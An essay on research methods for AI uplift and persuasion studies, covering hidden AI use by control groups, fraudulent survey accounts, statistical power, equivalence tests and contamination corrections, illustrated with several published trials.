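Researchers who run uplift studies regard cheating as a serious problem. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 of them for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). One pointed out that a control group with internet access can easily use a chatbot, whereas control patients in a drug trial probably can't get the drug. The interviewees' suggestions included lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network, and offering an "amnesty" at the end, when participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay.

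Some also suggested monitoring the control group and removing anyone who breaks the rules. This post-treatment exclusion can replace one bias with another. Suppose that 30% of people would use AI if assigned to the control arm, and that without AI they would get only 30% of answers right, while the other 70% would get about 44%. Without AI, the whole control arm would average about 40%. Removing the people who used AI leaves a control average of 44%. The treatment arm still includes people like them and averages 55%, so the study measures an effect of about 11 points instead of 15. Keeping everyone and dividing the difference in scores by the difference in AI use avoids this problem.

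Strict rules may also keep honest people away, which can bias a study without any fraud. In a study by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, software developers submitted their own tasks, and between 30% and 50% of them said they were holding some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR concluded that it was missing the tasks on which AI was likely to help most, so its estimate of how much AI helps was probably too low.

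Many uplift studies are also too small to give a clear answer even if everyone follows the rules. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people per arm, the study in the running example would detect a true uplift of 15 points only 36% of the time. If some control participants secretly use AI and some treatment participants ignore it, as in the example, that falls to 12%.

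A stricter significance threshold makes studies more likely to miss a real effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05. This reduces false positives, but with 200 people per arm it would cut power in the example from 86% to 59% without contamination, and from 32% to 10% with it.

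### Medical decisions by the public

Bean and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help ordinary people make medical decisions. According to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, a 2024 paper since updated, the study had 1,298 lay participants, ten medical scenarios and three language models. People with a model were no better than the control group at choosing an appropriate course of action and worse at identifying the relevant conditions. The models did well when they worked through the scenarios alone.

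Bean and colleagues put this down to poor communication. People left out information that the model needed, and they had trouble using its suggestions.

Dilution could help explain why the AI did not improve people's choices, but not why the AI group was worse at identifying conditions. If the hidden AI is equivalent to the study's and c + a is below one, dilution can shrink a positive effect towards zero but can't make it negative.

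Hidden AI use could reverse the result only if the control arm benefited more from AI than the treatment arm did. That is possible here because the models did much better alone than with a person. Suppose people identify 40% of conditions unaided and 45% by chatting with a model in their own words, while the model identifies 95% when someone pastes in the whole scenario. If 10% of the controls pasted in the scenario and nobody in the treatment arm did, the control arm would average 45.5%, slightly above the treatment arm's 45%.

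But a person willing to paste the scenario into a forbidden chatbot would probably also paste it into a permitted one. If 10% did so in each arm, the study would find an uplift of 4.5 points. For fraud to explain the result, pasting would have to be much more common among people who weren't allowed to use AI. A bonus for accuracy might have that effect, since the controls would need outside help more, but that seems unlikely.

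Poor communication is the better explanation. It explains why the models did better alone than with people, and the researchers found evidence of it in how people used the models. That evidence can't fully separate confusion from laziness, because a bored respondent and a sincere one who doesn't know which symptoms matter may both type too few details for the AI to help.

In a trial with 50 physicians, described in the same paper, access to a language model also did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. The sample is small, so this is weak evidence that the physicians gained nothing. But it does suggest that the gap between how well a model performs alone and how well people perform with it isn't limited to paid survey-takers.

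### Chatbots and web search

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared chatbots with search engines as sources of political knowledge in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). They recruited 1,147 UK residents through Prolific. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots, and rated all the statements again.

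People became better at telling true statements from false ones on the topics they had researched. The effect was 0.26 on the scale of the statistical model, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.32. The difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the two as increasing knowledge "to almost exactly the same extent".

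That is a fair description of the estimate, but the interval is also consistent with a considerable difference. If the average effect is 0.26, chatbots could have taught people anything from about 30% less than search to about two-thirds more. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance that differences between −0.05 and 0.05 were negligible, and they took the result as further support for no difference because the interval "fully encloses" that range. This is backwards, because the interval would have to fit inside the range to show that the difference is negligible. Even with an estimate of exactly zero, that would take nearly five times as many participants.

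This null result can therefore be explained without fraud. The experiment was too imprecise to show that chatbots and search are equivalent, and contamination would make it even less informative. If a fifth of the participants had ignored the tool they were given, the interval for the rest would run from about −0.11 to 0.16.

The sample can't have been mostly people who ignored the task, because participants showed a clear gain on the topics they researched. They averaged 18 minutes of research with a chatbot and 20 with a search engine. The only screening that Luettgau and colleagues describe is a compliance check, whose score they used as a background variable in the analysis. Dropout was similar in the two arms, at 5.9% with chatbots and 7.3% with search.

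Some people in the search arm may have opened a chatbot or read an AI-written summary at the top of their search results. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that most search engines now offer such features. But the simplest explanation for a small difference between the arms is that chatbots and search engines lead people to much the same facts.

The same paper reports another null result that has little to do with fraud. In an experiment with 1,711 people, a chatbot told to persuade changed beliefs no more than an ordinary one. But the software chose at random which side the persuasive chatbot would argue for, and the statistical model did not account for this, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The instructions also limited the chatbot to accurate information, so this result doesn't contradict the large persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

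In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey added a third arm to two similar experiments in the United States. Participants used ChatGPT, used Google, or had no help. Those with ChatGPT learned more than those with no help, but on most measures they did about as well as those with Google. The difference from the no-help arm shows that the samples contained enough attentive people to detect learning, which makes the lack of difference from Google much easier to interpret.

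### Two participants who did too well

Even before ChatGPT, researchers had to decide what to do about control results that looked too good. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could get reliable answers out of an unreliable model. The researchers hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Five answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and the other five answered questions about long stories that they had only five minutes to read. Everyone worked first with a language model and later, on different questions, without it.

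In each group, one person did far better than the others without AI. On the exam questions, that person got 84% right while the other four averaged 57%. On the stories, the figures were 89% and 49%. Bowman and colleagues excluded both people from the results. They could not fully rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the two, they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

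Copying from the study's own model would not have produced these scores, since the model got 57% on the exam questions and 59% on the stories when asked directly, and no more than 67% with better prompting. A participant cheating in 2022 would more likely have searched the web for the exam questions or found a way around the time limit. The participants also had no obvious motive to cheat, because Surge paid at least $20 an hour with no bonus for correct answers.

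Excluding them still affected the result, because Bowman and colleagues selected people by their scores in the condition without AI. On the exam questions, the model raised the remaining four participants' scores by 18 points, from 57% to 75%. If the excluded participant had scored between 84% and 100% with the model's help, the average gain for all five would have been between 15 and 18 points. For the stories, the gain was 28 points without the excluded participant and would have been roughly 23 to 25 with them. The model helped with or without the excluded people, but leaving them out made it look somewhat more useful. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing such people makes it harder to notice when a model fails to help.

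An unaided score of 84% would be more suspicious in a crowdsourced study today, when a participant can get that score by using a free chatbot. It would also be harder to investigate. Bowman and colleagues could form an opinion of each of their ten participants, who sent them pages of comments. A team with a thousand anonymous accounts would have only the scores and whatever the browser recorded.

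### A null result from a physical laboratory

Running a study in a physical laboratory rules out most of these problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 people with little laboratory experience who spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 at a site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, trying to learn techniques for producing a virus. The study gave half of them access to the internet and leading language models, and the other half access to the internet alone. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions in person, so nobody could have run a dozen accounts.

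The researchers supplied the laptops and phones and blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, on the devices and the network. In an exit survey, four of the 76 control participants said they had occasionally used AI, in at most a quarter of sessions. Even if those four had received the full benefit of AI, c would be about 5%. Leaving them out did not change any conclusion, though participants may have under-reported AI use at home.

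The main result was null. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the primary outcome, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Puppet accounts can't explain the null result, and hidden AI use probably contributed little.

The most obvious explanation for the null result is that hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw in the control arm, the study had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have hindered participants or helped them considerably.

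Other results from the trial are more consistent with a modest benefit. On the cell-growing task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the controls (p = 0.059, one-sided test). The model group also got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.6.

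People also had trouble getting good help from the models. On a DNA assembly task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Forty percent of the group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. That may mean heavier use doesn't help, but struggling participants may also have asked more questions.

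Zhang, Knight and colleagues used models from about the same period but tested biology tasks that people can do at a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Any hidden AI use by the controls would probably have reduced that figure. The contrast with the laboratory trial therefore has more to do with the tasks than with cheating, since a chatbot can answer written questions but can't do physical lab work.

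Checking identities in advance excludes puppet accounts more cheaply than bringing everyone to a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) recruited mainly through universities and targeted outreach, and manually vetted more than 2,000 registrants. That makes it much harder for one person to enter many times, but a real student with a verified degree can still ask a chatbot for help after being assigned to work without one.

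## What would make a null result credible?

A null result is credible when the study can rule out the smallest effect that would matter, even after allowing for respondents who never took in the treatment. Several of the null results discussed so far cannot rule out that effect without accounting for fraud at all. A null result is more credible if the same participants reacted to something else, the researchers set their screening rules before the treatment began, and the result held among participants with verified identities.

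### Ruling out an effect that matters

To argue that an effect is too small to matter, researchers need an equivalence test. They state the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. Lakens (2017) is a practical primer on the usual version, which uses two one-sided tests, one for whether the effect is below an upper bound and one for whether it is above a lower bound.

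Take the running example again, with 400 people per arm, a standard deviation of 25 points and so a standard error of 1.77. Suppose the study finds an effect of one point, and the team decided beforehand that five points would matter. The two test statistics are:

upper test: (1 − 5) / 1.77 = −2.26

lower test: (1 + 5) / 1.77 = 3.39

Both test statistics are further from zero than 1.645, the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the study rules out effects of five points or more in either direction. A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer, because each test leaves 5% in a single tail. The interval here runs from −1.9 to 3.9, which is inside the range from −5 to 5. The more familiar 95% interval sets a stricter standard, and it also fits inside that range, running from −2.5 to 4.5.

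A non-significant result is inconclusive if its interval extends beyond the bounds. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives the example of researchers who ask people to carry heavy boxes and hope this doesn't change their mood. The groups differ by 0.32 on the mood scale, and the researchers consider any difference under 0.5 trivial. With 15 people per group, the difference isn't significant, but the 90% interval extends to −0.99, so the study can't rule out a drop in mood that matters. With 200 people per group and the same averages, the study shows that mood fell, but by too little to matter.

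Most safety questions concern only the upper bound, because a chatbot that persuades less than expected is not a safety problem. Dropping the lower test reduces the number of participants needed. The study in the example would need about 430 people per arm with one test, and about 540 with two, to have a 90% chance of ruling out a five-point effect when the true effect is zero. If the chatbot actually moves people by one point, the single test needs about 670 per arm. A team that plans for a true effect of exactly zero will therefore often get an inconclusive result.

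The hardest part is choosing the bound. The chapter recommends stating it in the units of the scale, because a bound in standard deviations depends on the scatter in the sample. Fraud can increase that scatter. A bound of 0.2 standard deviations equals five points when the standard deviation is 25. If random clickers raise the standard deviation to 31, the same bound equals 6.2 points, so a larger effect would count as negligible because the data are worse.

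### Correcting the interval for contamination

An equivalence test on a contaminated sample can make a meaningful effect look negligible. Suppose the chatbot moves genuine participants by exactly five points, and five points is the smallest effect considered meaningful. The test should wrongly dismiss that effect as negligible only 5% of the time. If 35% of respondents ignore the treatment, the expected estimate falls to 3.25 points and the error rate rises to about 26%. With 4,000 people per arm, the error rate is about 93%, because the larger sample measures the diluted effect more precisely.

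The simplest correction reverses the mixture formula. If fraudulent respondents show no effect, the genuine effect is the measured effect divided by (1 − π), and the same division applies to both ends of the interval. For the study that found an effect of one point, this gives:

| Contamination rate | Corrected estimate | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | −1.9 to 3.9 | −2.5 to 4.5 |
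| 10% | 1.1 | −2.1 to 4.3 | −2.7 to 5.0 |
| 20% | 1.3 | −2.4 to 4.9 | −3.1 to 5.6 |
| 35% | 1.5 | −2.9 to 6.0 | −3.8 to 6.9 |
| 55% | 2.2 | −4.2 to 8.7 | −5.5 to 9.9 |

At a rate of 35%, the study no longer rules out an effect of five points by either standard. The correction can't turn a null result into a finding, because dividing both ends of the interval by the same number moves neither across zero. It only widens the range of effects that the study can't rule out.

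Researchers rarely know π, so a single corrected interval would look more certain than it is. They can instead report the rate at which their conclusion fails:

break-even rate = 1 − (upper end of the interval / smallest effect that matters)

This is 1 − 3.9/5, or 22%, for the 90% interval and about 11% for the 95% interval. Readers can then judge whether the sample was likely to be that bad. A rate of 22% would have been unremarkable on MTurk but would be surprising on Prolific, although nobody has counted the puppet accounts there. If the team has estimated π by checking some of the sample, it should report the interval at both ends of the plausible range for π. For instance, finding 20 bad accounts among 200 is compatible with a rate from about 7% to 15%.

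The assumption that fraudulent respondents show no effect matters too. The full correction is:

genuine effect = (measured effect − π × effect among fraudulent respondents) / (1 − π)

If π is 20% and those respondents ignore the chatbot, the upper end of the 90% interval is 4.9 points. It falls to 4.4 if they move two points towards the chatbot's position to please the researcher, and rises to 5.4 if they move two points away. If they react about 28% as strongly as genuine respondents, as suspect accounts did in the political science experiments, the break-even rate rises from 22% to about 30%. None of these calculations accounts for a puppeteer who carries an opinion from one arm to the other, or a control participant who secretly uses AI.

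### A treatment known to work

A positive control is a treatment that earlier research has shown to work, given to the same sample as the treatment under test. If the known treatment has no effect either, something is wrong with the sample or the procedure, and the null result is weak evidence about the AI. If the known treatment works, at least some participants were reading and reacting.

But a positive control can succeed in a badly contaminated sample. Morning Consult's *Replicating Experimental Findings with Online Panels* (2024) describes three well-known experiments run on three panels, with about 2,000 American respondents from each. The company's checks flagged 28–33% of each sample as duplicate, inattentive or fraudulent. Even with those respondents included, two of the experiments produced significant effects in the expected direction on all three panels. In one, people chose between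 two responses to a disease outbreak, described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. In the other, some people learned how few Americans pay estate tax before giving their opinion of it.

The flagged respondents shrank the effects, which were on average about 30% larger without them. If those respondents had ignored the treatments completely, removing them would have raised the effects by about 43%, so they probably reacted about a quarter as strongly as everyone else. Morning Consult has an interest in showing that its own checks work, but the figure is close to what the independent teams found on MTurk.

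Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) ran 33 replications of 12 published survey experiments early in the Covid-19 pandemic and found a similar pattern. The results nearly always matched the originals in sign and significance, but the effects averaged 73% of their earlier size, perhaps because respondents were less attentive. A reader should therefore compare a positive control's effect with its usual size, not just check that it is significant. In the running example, a treatment that normally moves people by 15 points would still reach significance about 97% of the time even if 55% of the sample ignored it.

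The shortfall is an unreliable estimate of contamination. If a treatment that normally produces ten points produces 7.3, dividing the null result's upper limit by 0.73 to correct for contamination raises it from 3.9 to 5.4. But with 400 people per arm, the 95% interval around 7.3 runs from about 3.8 to 10.8, so the shortfall could reflect severe contamination or none. The original effect may also have been an overestimate, or may differ between populations.

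The best positive control demands the same kind of attention as the main treatment. Someone who reads a three-line question about a disease may still skip five rounds of argument, so a better positive control for a persuasion study would be a second conversation of the same length, on a topic where chatbots reliably change minds. Famous experiments are also a poor choice because an AI agent may reproduce the expected result, as Westwood's did, and make the sample look unusually attentive. A short experiment at the start of an uplift study can't show whether participants in the control group later opened a chatbot.

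Even an honest, attentive sample can produce a false null. Kane (2024), in *More than meets the ITT*, sets out seven alternative explanations to consider before concluding that a treatment doesn't work. They include inattention, earlier exposure to the arguments, ceiling effects, and opposite effects that cancel out. The outcome measure may also be too noisy, or the treatment may fail to change what it was meant to change, which researchers can test with a manipulation check. In a study of whether an anxious mood makes people easier to persuade, for example, they would ask participants how anxious they feel. Kane notes that well under half of published experiments in political science include a manipulation check.

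### Screening before the treatment

Screening for attention before random assignment avoids post-treatment bias, but someone who reads an early question carefully may not read the treatment. A team of political scientists therefore added a mock vignette, a neutral news story of about 140 words that resembles the material in the real experiment. Everyone reads the same story and answers up to three factual questions about it, without being able to go back. The software assigns them to an arm only after they finish.

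The team repeated several published experiments, first giving some participants a mock vignette and questions about it. Effects were much larger among people who answered those questions well. In a nationally representative American sample, an argument against forgiving student loans reduced support by about four percentage points among people who got no questions right and by nearly 20 among those who got all three. On Lucid, effects across four experiments averaged 0.28 standard deviations among people with no correct answers and 0.76 among those with three. Overall effects were similar among participants who saw no mock vignette, so the extra reading doesn't seem to have changed how people responded.

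If inattention is hiding an effect, the estimated effect should grow as scores on the mock vignette rise. If the estimate is close to zero even among people who answered everything correctly, inattention is a much weaker explanation for the null result. Careful puppeteers and AI agents would also answer everything correctly, though, so a mock vignette needs other checks, such as browser fingerprints recorded on the first page.

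Any screen involves an arbitrary choice about how strict to be. Rettig and Blom (2024) note that researchers have struggled to find a cut-off that separates people who answer too fast from people who are merely quick. In an experiment by the polling company YouGov, more people passed an attention check when it came late in the survey, and when its text had no line break, so a pass rate partly depends on how the check is designed.

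Researchers can show how much their exclusion rule matters by reporting the result at several levels of strictness. *Excluding participants who failed the attention check* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) is a simple example. It is an appendix to their study of how users' short corrections affect misinformation in Brazil, India and the UK, and it repeats the analysis without participants who failed. One of the study's two attention checks came before the treatment.

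In the running example, with a true effect of five points and 35% fraud, the typical estimate is 3.25 points when nobody is removed. A screen that removes 40% of the fraudulent accounts and no genuine ones raises it to 3.8, and one that removes 75% raises it to 4.4. A steady rise like this would suggest that the full sample understates the effect. But the difference between the first and last estimates is only about 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.1, so chance could easily flatten or exaggerate the rise in a single study.

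Kane recommends registering all such analyses before collecting data, mainly to stop researchers from trying one after another until something becomes significant. Fixing the screening rule in advance also guards against the opposite problem in safety assessments, where a company that hopes to find no effect could choose the laxest screen and keep everyone who clicked through.

### How two studies from 2026 reported exclusions

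*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people work better with a language model if they believe it is a good one. Each of 162 people on Prolific used one of six models for three tasks, after reading a page that described the model accurately, oversold it or undersold it. The researchers set traps for bots, including a button that people couldn't see, and put three attention checks in the surveys. They also read every conversation. They replaced ten people, six for ignoring the tasks and four for doing too little.

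The reviewers didn't know which description each person had read, and they finished before anyone analysed the outcomes. This prevents them from favouring a result, but it doesn't prevent post-treatment bias, because they judged conversations that took place after the treatment. They could remove people for sending only one or two messages in at least two of the tasks, and the descriptions seem to have affected how many messages people sent. On the last task, people with an undersold model wrote fewer, longer messages than people with an oversold one, so the rule could have removed more people from the undersold group. Morabito and colleagues break down the ten removals by reason but not by description. If all ten came from one group and scored one standard deviation below the rest, replacing them would have raised that group's average by almost 0.2 standard deviations.

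The main null result was that the description did not significantly affect the quality of people's work. Improving the description by one step, from undersold to accurate or from accurate to oversold, raised quality by 0.14 standard deviations (p = 0.276). Improving the model by one step out of three raised it by 0.44 (p = 0.0006). The model's effect is a positive control because it shows that the scoring could detect real differences. But it doesn't prove that participants paid attention to the description, because someone who pasted in the instructions and submitted the reply would also do better with a better model. Stronger evidence of attention is that participants had to pass a three-question check on the description, and that before using the model they rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 if it was oversold and 4.79 if it was undersold.

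Inattention is therefore a poor explanation for this null result, but the sample was too small to show that descriptions don't matter. The p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8 standard deviations for the difference between overselling and underselling. At the top of that range, the description would matter nearly as much as the difference between the worst and best models. These data don't support the conclusion that quality depended only on the model's true capability.

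Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, removed far fewer people. They recruited 510 people on Prolific to judge the logic of 32 online comments, which were labelled as written by a human, an AI or both, or had no label. They excluded three people who had not finished and two who had failed attention checks, leaving 505. No two participants shared an IP address or GPS location. The attention checks came after assignment here too, but five exclusions could hardly matter. Even if all five belonged to one group of about 100 and gave the most extreme ratings possible, including them would shift that group's average by at most 0.2 on the five-point scale.

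Only two of 510 people failed a check, which is very few for a 26-minute task. The survey ended automatically for anyone who failed, so the real number may have been higher if the platform replaced them. The checks were also less thorough than reading every conversation, so a low number of exclusions is not by itself evidence of a clean sample.

The design provides better evidence that participants paid attention. The labels made no significant difference to ratings of comments with sound logic, but they made a large difference to ratings of comments with faulty logic, which averaged about 3.4 when the label named a human, alone or with AI assistance, and 2.4 to 2.6 otherwise. The same people read the same labels and used the same scale in both cases. Participants who had ignored the labels couldn't have produced the large difference, so inattention is unlikely to explain the null result.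 Few AI studies have a positive control so similar to the null result it supports.

### Repeating the study with verified people

The most direct way to find out whether fraud caused a null result is to repeat the study under conditions that make fraud difficult. Researchers can bring participants into a laboratory, or check each person's identity and watch them take part by video. Rilla and colleagues consider live sessions, in which participants answer aloud, the strongest form of verification. If a chatbot's true effect is five points and a third of the sample ignored it, the expected estimate is about 3.3 points. A study that found only one point must therefore also have been lowered by chance, and a repeat without fraud would typically find about five.

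Such laboratory repeats are often too small for a null result to add much to one from a large online study. With 75 people per arm, the 90% interval in the running example extends 6.7 points on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of exactly zero would not rule out an effect of five points.

Verified participants can be worth their higher price. With 35% contamination, a study needs about 2.4 times as many unverified people to rule out the same effect, even if the researchers know the rate and correct for it. On statistical grounds alone, it would therefore make sense to pay up to about 2.4 times as much for each verified person. At 10% contamination, that limit falls to about 1.2 times as much.

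### What the extra checks cost

Screening respondents with a mock vignette, like other checks, can leave a less representative sample. In the studies that used one, older people generally did better on the factual questions, and non-white respondents scored about 10 to 20 percentage points lower than white respondents. Kane advises researchers to report how the attentive group differs from the full sample, which would let readers judge whether a safety conclusion covers the people most likely to be at risk.

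Identity documents, webcams and voice recordings also intrude on privacy, and some honest people will refuse them. A study of AI persuasion on health or politics may lose the people who least want their views on record. Rilla and colleagues add that visible checks can change behaviour. Participants who see repeated warnings about AI may suspect that everyone else in the study is using it, or that their conversation partner is a machine. Repeatedly flagging genuine people by mistake may also make them lose trust in research and put in less effort.

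Researchers also have to decide whether to pay people who fail attention checks. Nahar and colleagues paid $4 for the full task and part of that to people who failed a check. Suppose 1,000 people take a study at that rate, 100 of them fraudulent, and a check at the end catches 75 of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine participants. The researcher has 120 flagged people, 45 of them genuine, and can't tell which ones. Paying all 120 costs $480. Refusing to pay them saves that money but withholds $180 from people who did the work, and on many platforms a rejection also damages their record.

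Moving the check to a short paid survey before the main study avoids most of this. A two-minute survey at about $9 an hour costs 30 cents per person, or $300 for 1,000 people, and anyone who fails is still paid for their time. But a puppeteer also collects the 30 cents, learns what the check looks like, and can try again from another account.
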